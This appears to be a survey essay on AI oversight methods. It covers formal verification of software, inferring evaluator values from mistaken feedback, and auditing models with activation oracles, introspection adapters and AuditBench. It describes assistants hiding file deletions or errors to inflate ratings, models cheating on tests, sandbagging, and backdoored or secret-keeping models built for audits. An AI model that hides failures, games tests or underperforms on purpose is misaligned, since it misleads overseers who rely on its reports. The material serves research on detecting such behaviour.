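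People can also disagree about which code a proof covers. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reports five new vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Someone who chose one of these libraries because it was called "verified" would be exposed to the vulnerabilities either way.

Researchers can test assumptions even when they can't prove them. *Keel* (2026) reports running a verified proof checker of the same name on about 64 million altered proof certificates. According to the paper, this couldn't strengthen the proof used to verify Keel, but it tested that proof's assumptions, such as whether the compiled program behaved as its mathematical description predicted. Keel never crashed or mishandled memory, while the same tests found several bugs in an existing checker.

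### Proofs about 123 libraries

Despite these gaps, formal methods now achieve results that were impractical a few years ago. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long. The original 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and people needed months to check it.

The most ambitious software project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The method starts from small test programs that developers had already written to try out their libraries on random inputs:

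1. Compile the library and its test program into one program for a RISC-V processor, a type of chip with a published design.
2. Generate a formal statement that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Have Claude write a proof, and check it with the proof assistant Rocq.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, have it repair the library and prove the statement for the repaired version.

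The proof covers every input up to the limit, while ordinary testing tries only a sample. The project covered 239 test programs and found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Claude could have made a library "safe" by removing any code that might crash, so the designers penalised repairs and kept a record of them for people to audit. Nobody needs to read the proofs, which are typically about 600,000 lines long.

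People still need to trust the test program and formal statement, the model of the processor and operating system, and the checker. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) think the test programs are the weak point, because each one usually makes a single fixed sequence of calls to its library. They illustrate this with an invented library for reading data in pieces. Its test program opens the data, reads once and closes it, and never crashes. But suppose there are 64 bytes of data and a user reads 40 bytes twice. Only 24 bytes remain for the second read, yet the library reads 40, running 16 bytes past the end. The proof about the test program would be correct even though the library has a serious bug.

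Their remedy is a test program that can make any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. Proving that this program never crashes would cover every user who follows those rules. Lim and colleagues wrote such programs for 29 libraries but published them as challenges for AI provers, not as finished proofs. These proofs are harder because they have to cover sequences of any length. The rules also have to be right. If they forbid something that users really do, the proof will again leave it out.

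### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

The 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the same approach for AI systems that act in the world. A *world model* would describe mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* would state which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The guarantee also depends on a sound verifier and a faithful specification.

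Suppose an AI system runs a factory, and the specification requires that at most 0.5% of the running machines be faulty. The system stops every machine whose alarm sounds. According to the world model, at most 2% of machines are faulty, the alarm detects at least 85% of faults, and it sounds on at most 10% of healthy machines. In the worst case, faulty machines with silent alarms make up 0.3% of all machines, and healthy machines with silent alarms make up 88.2%. About 0.34% of the machines left running are then faulty, which meets the specification.

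Nobody has a trusted forward model of the physical world. Software is the easiest case, because people designed the processor and wrote down how it should behave. Yet *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that a project to verify xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor. Such models also leave out some behavior of real chips, such as Rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data in the row next to it. A specification about serious harm would often need models of people, economies or living cells, which are far less reliable than models of chips.

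Supporters of the proposal reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can use ranges instead of exact numbers, as in the factory example, so that the guarantee holds for every value within them. Designers can also limit a system to a narrow task, monitor it, and switch to a safe fallback when observations contradict the model.

This reply works well when someone can measure the ranges, but less well when they have to guess. Suppose 2% of machines are faulty, 5% of healthy ones set off the alarm, and the alarm has deteriorated so that it detects only 70% of faults. About 0.64% of the running machines are then faulty, which breaks the specification. A monitor that counts alarms wouldn't detect this, because 6.3% of machines would set off the alarm and the world model allows up to 11.8%. Overseers face the same limit when they look for errors in a simulator without ground truth.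 The designer could more cautiously assume that the alarm might detect as few as 50% of faults. But the worst case would then be 1.1% faulty, and the system could no longer meet the specification just by stopping the machines that set off the alarm.

Formal proof has progressed furthest with software. The 123 libraries and xv6 are impressive results, but neither concerns a trained AI model or the effects of its actions on people. The xv6 project also gives some idea of the shift towards work on specifications that Ammann expects in Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme closely associated with the proposal. AI agents helped write its proofs, which the researchers didn't have to inspect. But the researchers had to lay out the overall plan and help design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

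## Can a human evaluator be treated as an instrument with a known forward model?

Formal specifications require people to write down what they want in advance. With feedback, people only have to react to what an AI system did, and the overseer infers what they want from their reactions. The evaluator's values are the latent quantity, and the feedback is the observation. But feedback also depends on what the evaluator believes happened, and that belief may be wrong. If the overseer knows how the evaluator forms beliefs, even mistaken feedback can reveal the values behind it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, worked out when this is possible. Their proposal is purely theoretical, and experimental evidence on related methods is limited.

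### Inferring values from noisy choices

The usual forward model of human choice assumes that people tend to pick what they value more but make random mistakes, especially when the options are close. Call everything an AI system does in one attempt an *episode*, s, and let G(s) be how much the evaluator would value it if fully informed. The evaluator then prefers episode s to episode s′ with probability

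P(s over s′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [G(s) − G(s′)]))

where β measures how reliable the choices are. People who choose this way are called *Boltzmann-rational*. If β is 1 and one episode is worth 2 more than the other, the evaluator picks it 88% of the time. Inversion runs the formula backwards, so someone who picks an episode 88% of the time must value it 2 more. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, typically relies on this model.

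If evaluators see everything, enough of their choices determine the value of every episode up to a constant, which doesn't affect which one is best. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked in *When Your AIs Deceive You* what happens when evaluators see only part of an episode. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. An evaluator who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. If the evaluator is optimistic, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

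RLHF therefore favours whatever looks best to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues consider the case where a given episode always looks the same to the evaluator and the assistant that looks best isn't the best one. They prove that this assistant shows *deceptive inflation* (making its results look better than they are), *overjustification* (sacrificing real results to make a good impression), or both. An evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly would still give feedback that was right on average, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic.

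### Separating what happened from what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré describe each episode by its *features*, the properties the evaluator cares about. Their model has four parts, written here in simple notation:

- aᵢ(s) is how much of feature i the episode actually has.
- o is what the evaluator observes of the episode.
- bᵢ(o) is how much of feature i the evaluator believes the episode has, after observing o. This is the belief function.
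- vᵢ is how much the evaluator values one unit of feature i.

The episode's true value and the evaluator's feedback are weighted sums with the same weights:

G(s) = v₁a₁(s) + v₂a₂(s) + …

feedback(o) = v₁b₁(o) + v₂b₂(o) + …

The overseer uses the known feedback and belief function to solve the second equation for the values v, then substitutes them into the first. This can give the correct value of an episode that the evaluator misjudged.

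For example, suppose a coding assistant's work has two features. Passing the tests is worth 2, and deleting one of the user's files is worth −5. The tests pass in all three episodes below. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the tests and the second is for the deletion.

| Episode | What happened (a) | What the evaluator believes (b) | Feedback | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
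| Hidden deletion | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | −3 |
| Visible deletion | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −3 | −3 |

If the evaluator never perceives a deletion, the overseer learns only that v₁ = 2. The scores would be the same whether a deletion were worth −5, 0 or 100. A single visible deletion with a score of −3 shows that v₁ + v₂ = −3, so v₂ = −5. The overseer can then give the episode with the hidden deletion its true value of −3, even though the evaluator scored it 2. If the evaluator chose between episodes instead of scoring them, the overseer would learn only the differences in value between episodes. That would still be enough to find v₂, because the third row's value minus the first's is −5.

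A wrong belief function can be worse than none. If the overseer assumes that the evaluator noticed the hidden deletion, the score of 2 implies that 2 + v₂ = 2, so v₂ = 0 and deleting a file appears harmless. That answer fits the first two rows, but the third row would contradict it, because v₂ can't be both 0 and −5. As with a misspecified simulator, the overseer can discover the error only if the data include a case where it leads to a contradiction.

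### When feedback settles the answer

Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves open the *ambiguity*. Suppose someone changes the values by amounts w₁, w₂ and so on, chosen so that every feedback score stays the same:

w₁b₁(o) + w₂b₂(o) + … = 0 for every observation o

If a change that leaves the feedback the same would alter an episode's true value, the feedback can't determine that value. A belief model is *complete* if no such change alters the true value of any episode, and the ambiguity disappears exactly when the model is complete. Completeness is a form of identifiability, applied to the value of episodes.

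An equivalent test is whether the overseer can build each episode's actual features by adding and subtracting multiples of the evaluator's beliefs. With only the first two rows of the table, every belief is (1, 0), and no multiple of that equals (1, 1). The third row adds the belief (1, 1).

The model can be complete even if the evaluator is uncertain about a deletion. Suppose a strange message in the log makes the evaluator think there is a 10% chance that a file is gone. The belief is (1, 0.1) and the score is 1.5. Since (1, 1) equals ten times (1, 0.1) minus nine times (1, 0), the value of an episode with a deletion is 10 × 1.5 − 9 × 2 = −3, which is correct. But this calculation also multiplies any error in the 1.5 score by ten, so a careless score of 1.7 would have given −1. Completeness guarantees the right answer only when the feedback is exact or there is enough of it to average out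 the noise.

If the evaluator's suspicion is the same in every episode, the overseer can't work out the test value and the deletion value separately. For example, if the evaluator always thinks there is a 10% chance of a deletion, the overseer learns only that v₁ + 0.1v₂ = 1.5, which would also be true if the test value were 1.5 and the deletion value were 0.

The overseer doesn't always need to know the value of each feature separately. Suppose the assistant always deletes a file and its backup together, and the evaluator sometimes notices both. The overseer can then learn from the feedback how bad it is to lose the pair, but not how much of the harm comes from losing the backup. That breakdown matters only if the assistant starts deleting one without the other.

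### Models that cover the true one

In practice, nobody knows exactly which features an evaluator cares about or how the evaluator forms beliefs. Lang and Forré therefore let the overseer use a different model, perhaps with many more features. This model *covers* the true model if, whatever the evaluator's values are, some set of weights on its features reproduces every episode's true value and every feedback score. They prove that if a covering model is also complete, any weights that fit the feedback give every episode its correct value.

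The proof is short. Because the model covers the true one, at least one set of weights fits the feedback and gives the correct values. The overseer may find a different set that also fits. But completeness means that any two sets that fit the same feedback give every episode the same value, so the overseer's set must also give the correct values.

For example, suppose the overseer thinks that the evaluator notices deletions either when the log prints a warning or when the log is short, but the overseer doesn't know which. The overseer can use a model with two deletion features that both equal 1 whenever the assistant deletes a file. In the belief function, the first equals 1 only if there was also a warning, and the second only if the log was also short. Weights of 2, −5 and 0 reproduce everything if the warning theory is right, and weights of 2, 0 and −5 do if the short-log theory is right.

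The model therefore covers both theories. Suppose the evaluator gives a score of −3 to an episode with a deletion, a warning and a short log. Under both theories, the evaluator noticed this deletion, so the two deletion weights must add up to −5. The overseer can then value any deletion correctly without finding out which theory is true. Feedback is most useful when all plausible belief models imply that the evaluator noticed the same things.

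Covering still requires one of the theories to be right. If the evaluator never reads the log, the score for that episode is 2, and the overseer will conclude that deletions do no harm. Adding features to cover more possibilities can also make the model incomplete. If the model treats deleted source files and deleted settings files as separate features, the overseer can value both only if the evaluator has noticed a deletion of each kind.

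Lang and Forré propose using *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, to construct a covering model. A foundation model could estimate what happened from the full record of an episode, and estimate the evaluator's beliefs from the part the evaluator saw. It may well have learned features for most things people care about. But it could detect a subtle clue in the log that a tired evaluator would miss, and its estimate of the evaluator's beliefs would then make the mistake that reduces the penalty for a deletion to 0.

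### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes

Trying to also learn the belief function from the feedback can fail. In the two-feature example, a score of 2 for a deletion could come from someone who hates deletions and missed this one, or from someone who noticed it and didn't care.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that, in general, behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants. A person who always avoids deleting files may dislike deletions and choose sensibly, or may like deletions and always choose the opposite of what they want. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more data can't distinguish them. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both the values and the way the person chooses adds almost no complexity. The overseer therefore has to assume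 something about how people choose.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* presents an algorithm that uses such an assumption to learn both the rewards of different items and the reliability of each crowdworker from the workers' comparisons. It assumes that the items have the same rewards for everyone and that workers differ only in how reliably they choose the better item. Under these assumptions, a worker who often disagrees with the others is probably careless or answering at random.

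That works if errors are independent. Suppose ten evaluators compare two episodes. The first contains a hidden deletion and is worth −3. In the second, the assistant does nothing, which is worth 0. Nine evaluators miss the deletion and prefer the first episode, while the tenth checks the files and prefers the second. A method that assumes only random errors will probably mark the tenth evaluator as unreliable.

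### How much damage a wrong model of the evaluator does

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared different kinds of human irrationality in randomly generated decision problems and a simulated driving task. When the system inferring a person's values had a correct model of that person's irrationality, the irrationality sometimes hurt the inference and sometimes helped it. Assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational hurt the inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did.

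One of its examples is a person on a grid who looks at most four steps ahead. The person walks to a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away for them to consider. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one, since otherwise the person would have gone to the top. The person's behaviour doesn't support that conclusion, because they never compared the two rewards.

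Mistakes about which options a person had can cause similar errors. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that people value flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, by their true values, of the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot infers values close to the opposite. The paper also finds that some of these mistakes are much less harmful than others, so a designer who is unsure which options a person had could choose to err in the safer direction.

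How much a small error in the human model affects the inferred values depends on the assumptions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred values if someone chooses the biases to do as much damage as possible. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the human model. They checked this on control tasks with simulated and human data.

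Both outcomes can occur with the coding assistant. Suppose the evaluator notices some share of deletions, and the overseer divides the average drop in score by the share that the overseer believes they notice:

inferred value = −5 × (true share noticed / assumed share noticed)

If the evaluator notices 40% of deletions and the overseer assumes 44%, the inferred value is −4.5, close to the true value of −5. If the evaluator notices 1% and the overseer assumes 0.1%, the inferred value is −50. The second assumption was off by less than one percentage point, compared with four for the first, but it made the answer ten times too large. An overseer should therefore be especially careful with anything the evaluator rarely notices.

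*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers people's values from what they do rather than from their ratings. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares the standard forward models. A model that assumes people always act optimally isn't robust to any misspecification, while the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds. But none of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how people discount the future or how their actions affect the world. For example, a person who values each reward 20% less for every day of delay would choose 1 unit today over 1.5 units in two days, since 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96. A model that assumes no discounting would put the value of the later reward below 1 unit instead of at 1.5.

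A later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows exactly which errors each standard model tolerates. It also shows that the Boltzmann model leaves little ambiguity about the values as long as the overseer uses them in the environment where the behaviour was recorded. This result is of little help to an overseer who wants to apply values learned on easy tasks to tasks that nobody can judge.

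### Experiments with unreliable feedback

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested Lang and Forré's full proposal, although they called for such experiments. The closest evidence comes from methods that model only part of what an evaluator knows or gets wrong.

Lang and colleagues report proof-of-concept experiments in which modelling what the evaluator couldn't see improved the trained system's performance. Their analysis assumes the designer knows the evaluator's beliefs, which is the hardest condition to meet with real people.

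*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the usual formula for choices according to how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. This is encouraging because ordinary preference models often reward length or agreement with the user. But these models could still be wrong about which claims are true.

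*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) treats an AI evaluator as an instrument with known error rates. The evaluator looks at the screen and decides whether an agent completed its task. The researchers estimate its false-acceptance and false-rejection rates on separate calibration cases, then correct the rewards used in training. A standard correction for rewards of 0 and 1 is

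corrected reward = (reward − false-acceptance rate) / (1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate)

If the evaluator accepts 5% of failed attempts and rejects 10% of successful ones, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.12 and a rejected one gets −0.06. The average reward is then 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. The paper reports that this correction made rewards more accurate, but warns that the evaluator has blind spots, such as outcomes that are hard to see on the screen.

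A correction with fixed rates can't fix a blind spot because it shifts and scales every reward in the same way, so the behaviour that earned the most before still earns the most. If the evaluator accepts every hidden deletion, a hidden deletion and an honest success both earn 1.12. A belief model can do better because its correction depends on what happened and what the evaluator could see.

The most recent theory on imperfect belief models, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), considers a system that can't directly observe everything that matters, such as a user's goals. The system estimates these hidden facts from the whole history of an interaction, and the paper bounds the errors that arise when it does this with an imperfect model. The bounds apply to the system's own beliefs, so they don't show how well anyone can model an evaluator's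 beliefs.

### Measuring what an evaluator notices

A factory can calibrate an alarm by testing it on machines with known faults. A designer could calibrate an evaluator in the same way by deleting files in 100 test episodes, having the evaluator score each one, and then asking what they think happened. The designer only needs to know that a deletion occurred, not how bad it is.

If the evaluator noticed 40 of the 100 deletions, the true share it notices is probably between 31% and 50%. Suppose the average score was 2 without a deletion and 0 with one. Dividing the drop of 2 by the share noticed puts the value of a deletion between about −4 and −6.5, which is easily precise enough to tell the assistant not to delete files.

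But measuring evaluators could change how they evaluate. An evaluator who expects questions about deleted files will start looking for deletions, so the designer should ask only after all the scoring is done, or use a separate group of evaluators. The result may also go out of date. Suppose evaluators check the work they understand and trust the assistant on the rest. As the assistant takes on harder tasks, they will trust more of its work and notice fewer deletions. If the share they notice falls from 40% to 10% and the overseer still assumes 40%, the overseer will put the value of a deletion at −1.25. That penalty is smaller than the 2 points for passing the tests, so the assistant would learn to delete a file whenever doing so makes the tests pass.

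Besides the evaluator's values, the overseer also has to know what happened in each episode, which is a(s) in Lang and Forré's equations. A program can detect deleted files by comparing the files before and after, but no program can yet check whether an AI system's report was honest. An overseer might have to ask the system itself, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, a robustly capable system will learn to report what the evaluator believes.

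## Can a model trained on planted facts read what another AI has learned?

A model trained on planted facts can read some of what another AI has learned, at least when researchers planted that too. A *planted fact* is a behaviour, secret or property that researchers build into an AI model so that they know the right answer when they audit it. Models trained on known examples have found hidden behaviours that other teams planted by quite different methods. However, these models also give many wrong answers, and nearly all the tests use planted behaviours, which may be easier to read than behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

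### Planting as a forward model

With planted facts, a system has less chance to learn to report whatever its evaluators believe, because the right answer comes from what researchers trained into the model. The latent quantity is what a model has learned. The observation is its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, or its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. The forward model is training itself:

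1. Choose a behaviour, such as adding mistakes when a user asks for help with spelling.
2. *Fine-tune* a copy of a language model on examples of the behaviour, which means training it further.
3. Pair the copy's weights or activations with a description of the behaviour.
4. Repeat this for many behaviours, and train a reader to produce the descriptions.
5. Apply the reader to a model whose behaviours nobody knows.

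The training in step 2 is real, so the designer has no simulated physics to get wrong. The main risk is that the unknown model acquired its behaviour in some other way. Similarly, engineers could learn what faulty machines sound like by recording healthy ones they had damaged. The recordings would be genuine, but a bearing hit with a hammer may not sound like one that wore out over ten years.

### Reading activations

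Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle receives an ordinary question, such as "Is this statement true?", together with some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation from the model they are studying:

new activation = a + |a| × (t / |t|)

Here a is the oracle's own activation, t is the other model's, and the bars mean length. The oracle therefore receives only the direction of t, at a scale it can handle.

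The oracle learned from about a million examples to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, classify the text a model was processing, and predict the words just before or after that text. The researchers had the text, so they knew the answers. None of the training activations came from fine-tuned models. In the hardest tests, the answer was only in a fine-tuned model's weights, so the oracle had to do something that none of its training examples required.

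One test used 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting a model's internals. In another test, the models followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. Simple prompting tricks also worked well, but the oracle matched or beat the best of them on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

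An oracle might also do well just by reconstructing the text that produced the activations. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. Oracles for three openly available models correctly named details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So oracles can extract some facts that are not in the text, but they miss most of them.

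More varied training examples generally helped, but more specialised ones can do harm. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on activations from secret-keeping models and found that the oracles could develop blind spots for particular concepts instead of getting better at finding secrets. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found that training on one task at a time made oracles forget the others, and recommends taking at least 10% of the data from other tasks at every stage.

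### Making a model describe its own training

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) takes the change in weights as its input. Its method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra weight changes that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it learned:

answering model = original model + fine-tuning change + adapter

The order of addition makes no difference, so an overseer can think of the adapter either as helping the fine-tuned model describe itself or as turning the original model into a reader that takes the fine-tuning change as input.

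Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that this method is fragile when the test models come from a different kind of fine-tuning. Their benchmark had 4,660 training models, each of which favoured a topic only when a prompt began with a secret phrase. The method scored close to the maximum on 100 new topics, but did less well when the researchers changed the size of the fine-tuning adapters. In another experiment, it quickly memorised its training models.

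Boëlle and colleagues made more training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions. On ordinary language tasks such as translation, this raised the average score from 3.95 to 4.24 out of 5 when all the fine-tuned models used the smallest adapters. The test models were new, but the descriptions of their tasks had all appeared in training, so the result shows that the reader can recognise a familiar task in a new model. The method also assumes that the combined description fits the averaged model, because nobody trained the combined behaviour directly. Earlier research suggests that averaging two models with a common origin produces behaviour between the two.

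In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) scaled up the same idea. They fine-tuned 682 models in eight categories, including models with harmless quirks, models that behave badly only after a trigger, and models that hide their abilities. They trained their main adapter on six of the categories, first to describe the planted behaviours and then to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones. The method worked much better on larger models. Adapters correctly described 37.7% of new behaviours from the training categories in models with 600 million weights, and 77.3% in models with 14 billion.

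These labels record what the researchers tried to teach, which is not always what a model learned. Some models in one category never showed their planted behaviour in tests. Removing those models from training made no clear difference to the adapter.

### The AuditBench test

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a shared test built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring Russia's interests. There are four versions for each behaviour because the researchers taught it through either example conversations or documents describing it, then gave the model either weaker or stronger training against confessing. An investigator, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with each version, uses whatever extra tool it has, and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if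 any guess is right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the target model. The best of them had the target continue pieces of text outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Tools that inspect internals, including Activation Oracles, helped with some models and not others. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker training against confessing, but lowered the average by almost 4 points on models given the stronger training. Some individual gains were much larger. In one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an Activation Oracle.

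The investigator sometimes guessed badly even when it had good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool pointed the investigator towards the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

Using the same investigator, Shenoy and colleagues report a 59% success rate with their adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that inspects a model's internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead over clever prompting may be closer to one point than six. Boëlle and colleagues measured how often an adapter stated the hidden behaviour without an investigator, and found that averaging models raised this rate by 4.7 points.

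AuditBench has no clean models, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter often raises them, as it tends to report some behaviours from its training set even in models that don't have them. The mix of training examples also affects what an adapter reports, much as a prior would. Earlier adapters described harmful AuditBench behaviours 40.5% of the time, but 25.6% when their training examples included models trained to be benign experts.

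### Which answers can an overseer trust?

A reader that is often wrong can still be useful if it signals which answers are reliable, but Activation Oracles don't do this by default. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested several ways to get such a signal, using models that hide one of 20 secret words. The table's last three columns give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

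| Oracle | Right in free text | Right when scoring 20 listed words | Confidence the oracle states | Agreement among 20 answers | Score on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle's own confidence ratings were uninformative, because it answered "100" almost every time but was right only 22% of the time. Repeating a question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up gave a much better measure of confidence.

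The best results came from listing the possible words and measuring the probability the oracle gave each one. In free text, many wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which the list excluded. With the list, every oracle was right at least 90% of the time on the more confident half of its answers.

An overseer looking for an unknown goal has no such list. Even with one, if the secret word isn't on the list, this method still picks one of the 20 candidates and has no way to show that all of them are wrong. Torrielli and colleagues describe the case without a list or known examples as the hardest and most important for auditing, and recommend using agreement there to decide which answers to check first.

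### Do planted behaviours resemble ordinary ones?

Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually obvious traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 planted models with their originals and often identified the subject of the fine-tuning, even from activations on unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those left by realistic training, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning. With this problem in mind, Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models whose fine-tuning included 50% to 90% ordinary chat.

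*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they used several training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. They then measured how often an investigator using an Activation Oracle identified the quirk.

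In the most realistic method, the researchers built the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. They also made "student" models by training a clean model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk.

| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, within a normal training stage | 10.8% |
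| Student of a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained on preferred and rejected answers | 5.6% |

Even when two models show the same quirk equally often, it can be several times harder to read in one than in the other, depending on how each model acquired it. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used to plant a quirk directly has an unnatural style, which may make the quirk easier to read. A student model trained on another model's ordinary-sounding answers may not pick up that style.

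Mixing in unrelated data was an unreliable remedy. Across eight comparisons, it made quirks harder for oracles to read in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. All the models had about a billion weights, and the quirks were harmless, so the exact percentages may not apply to deception in a large model. But a high score on one kind of planted model is weak evidence about any other kind.

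Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in unrelated ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares two models that show the same quirk 71% of the time. One answers ordinary questions normally, while the other degenerates into repetition. A tool that distinguishes the second model from a healthy one might be detecting the damage instead of the quirk.

The best evidence that readers can handle unfamiliar models comes from other tests by Shenoy and colleagues. They made nine models that obey encoded harmful requests but otherwise behave normally. Their adapter had not been trained on any examples involving coded messages. For seven of the nine models, the adapter's reports led to a correct description at least once in five attempts, and the overall success rate was 57.8%. The reports described how the model no longer refused harmful requests, but never mentioned the code.

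They also tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a scoring system and hide this. The model reported 2 of its 52 related behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, including one it had generalised to without direct training. It never stated the goal that connected them. An overseer reading those reports would know about some of the behaviours but would still have to work out their purpose.

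A third test used two models that deliberately underperform, which specialists had failed to find reliably with ten other methods. The adapter reported some kind of underperformance in 33.0% of responses about these models, compared with 15.8% for similar models without the behaviour. An overseer could easily tell these rates apart with enough responses, but two models are too few to know how much the rate varies between models. The adapter also didn't describe the models' specific behaviour.

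Shenoy and colleagues also tested behaviours that were already in the original model when they trained the adapter. This may be closest to the case that matters, since an ordinary model's bad behaviours aren't added as a separate change at the end. The adapter correctly described two hidden behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when they were newly added, but only 8% and 10% of the time when they were there from the start. Without an adapter, the rates were zero.

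Szablewski and colleagues similarly found that the methods they tested generally worked best when comparing the planted model with a version that lacked the quirk. Many frontier models have no natural version to compare with.

Each of these tests measures how well a reader handles behaviours planted in a new way. They don't show whether it could find a goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training, because researchers would need to know about the goal to grade the answer. Researchers could test the reader on habits that developers have already discovered in ordinary models by other means. But existing methods can already find those habits, so a reader might do well on them and still miss habits those methods can't find.

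### Reading weights without special training

Frontier models can sometimes spot a planted problem without being trained to read other models. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model produced gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. Astra could read the files but couldn't run any code.

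When the poison was part of the model's training from the start, Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs. When the researchers added it afterwards, Astra chose correctly in 7 of 10, and guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. In another test, Astra chose between a harmless adapter and one that made a model lie or run a scam. It was right in 23 of 32 cases, and guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. With adapters that made a model misbehave only after a keyword, Astra did no better than chance.

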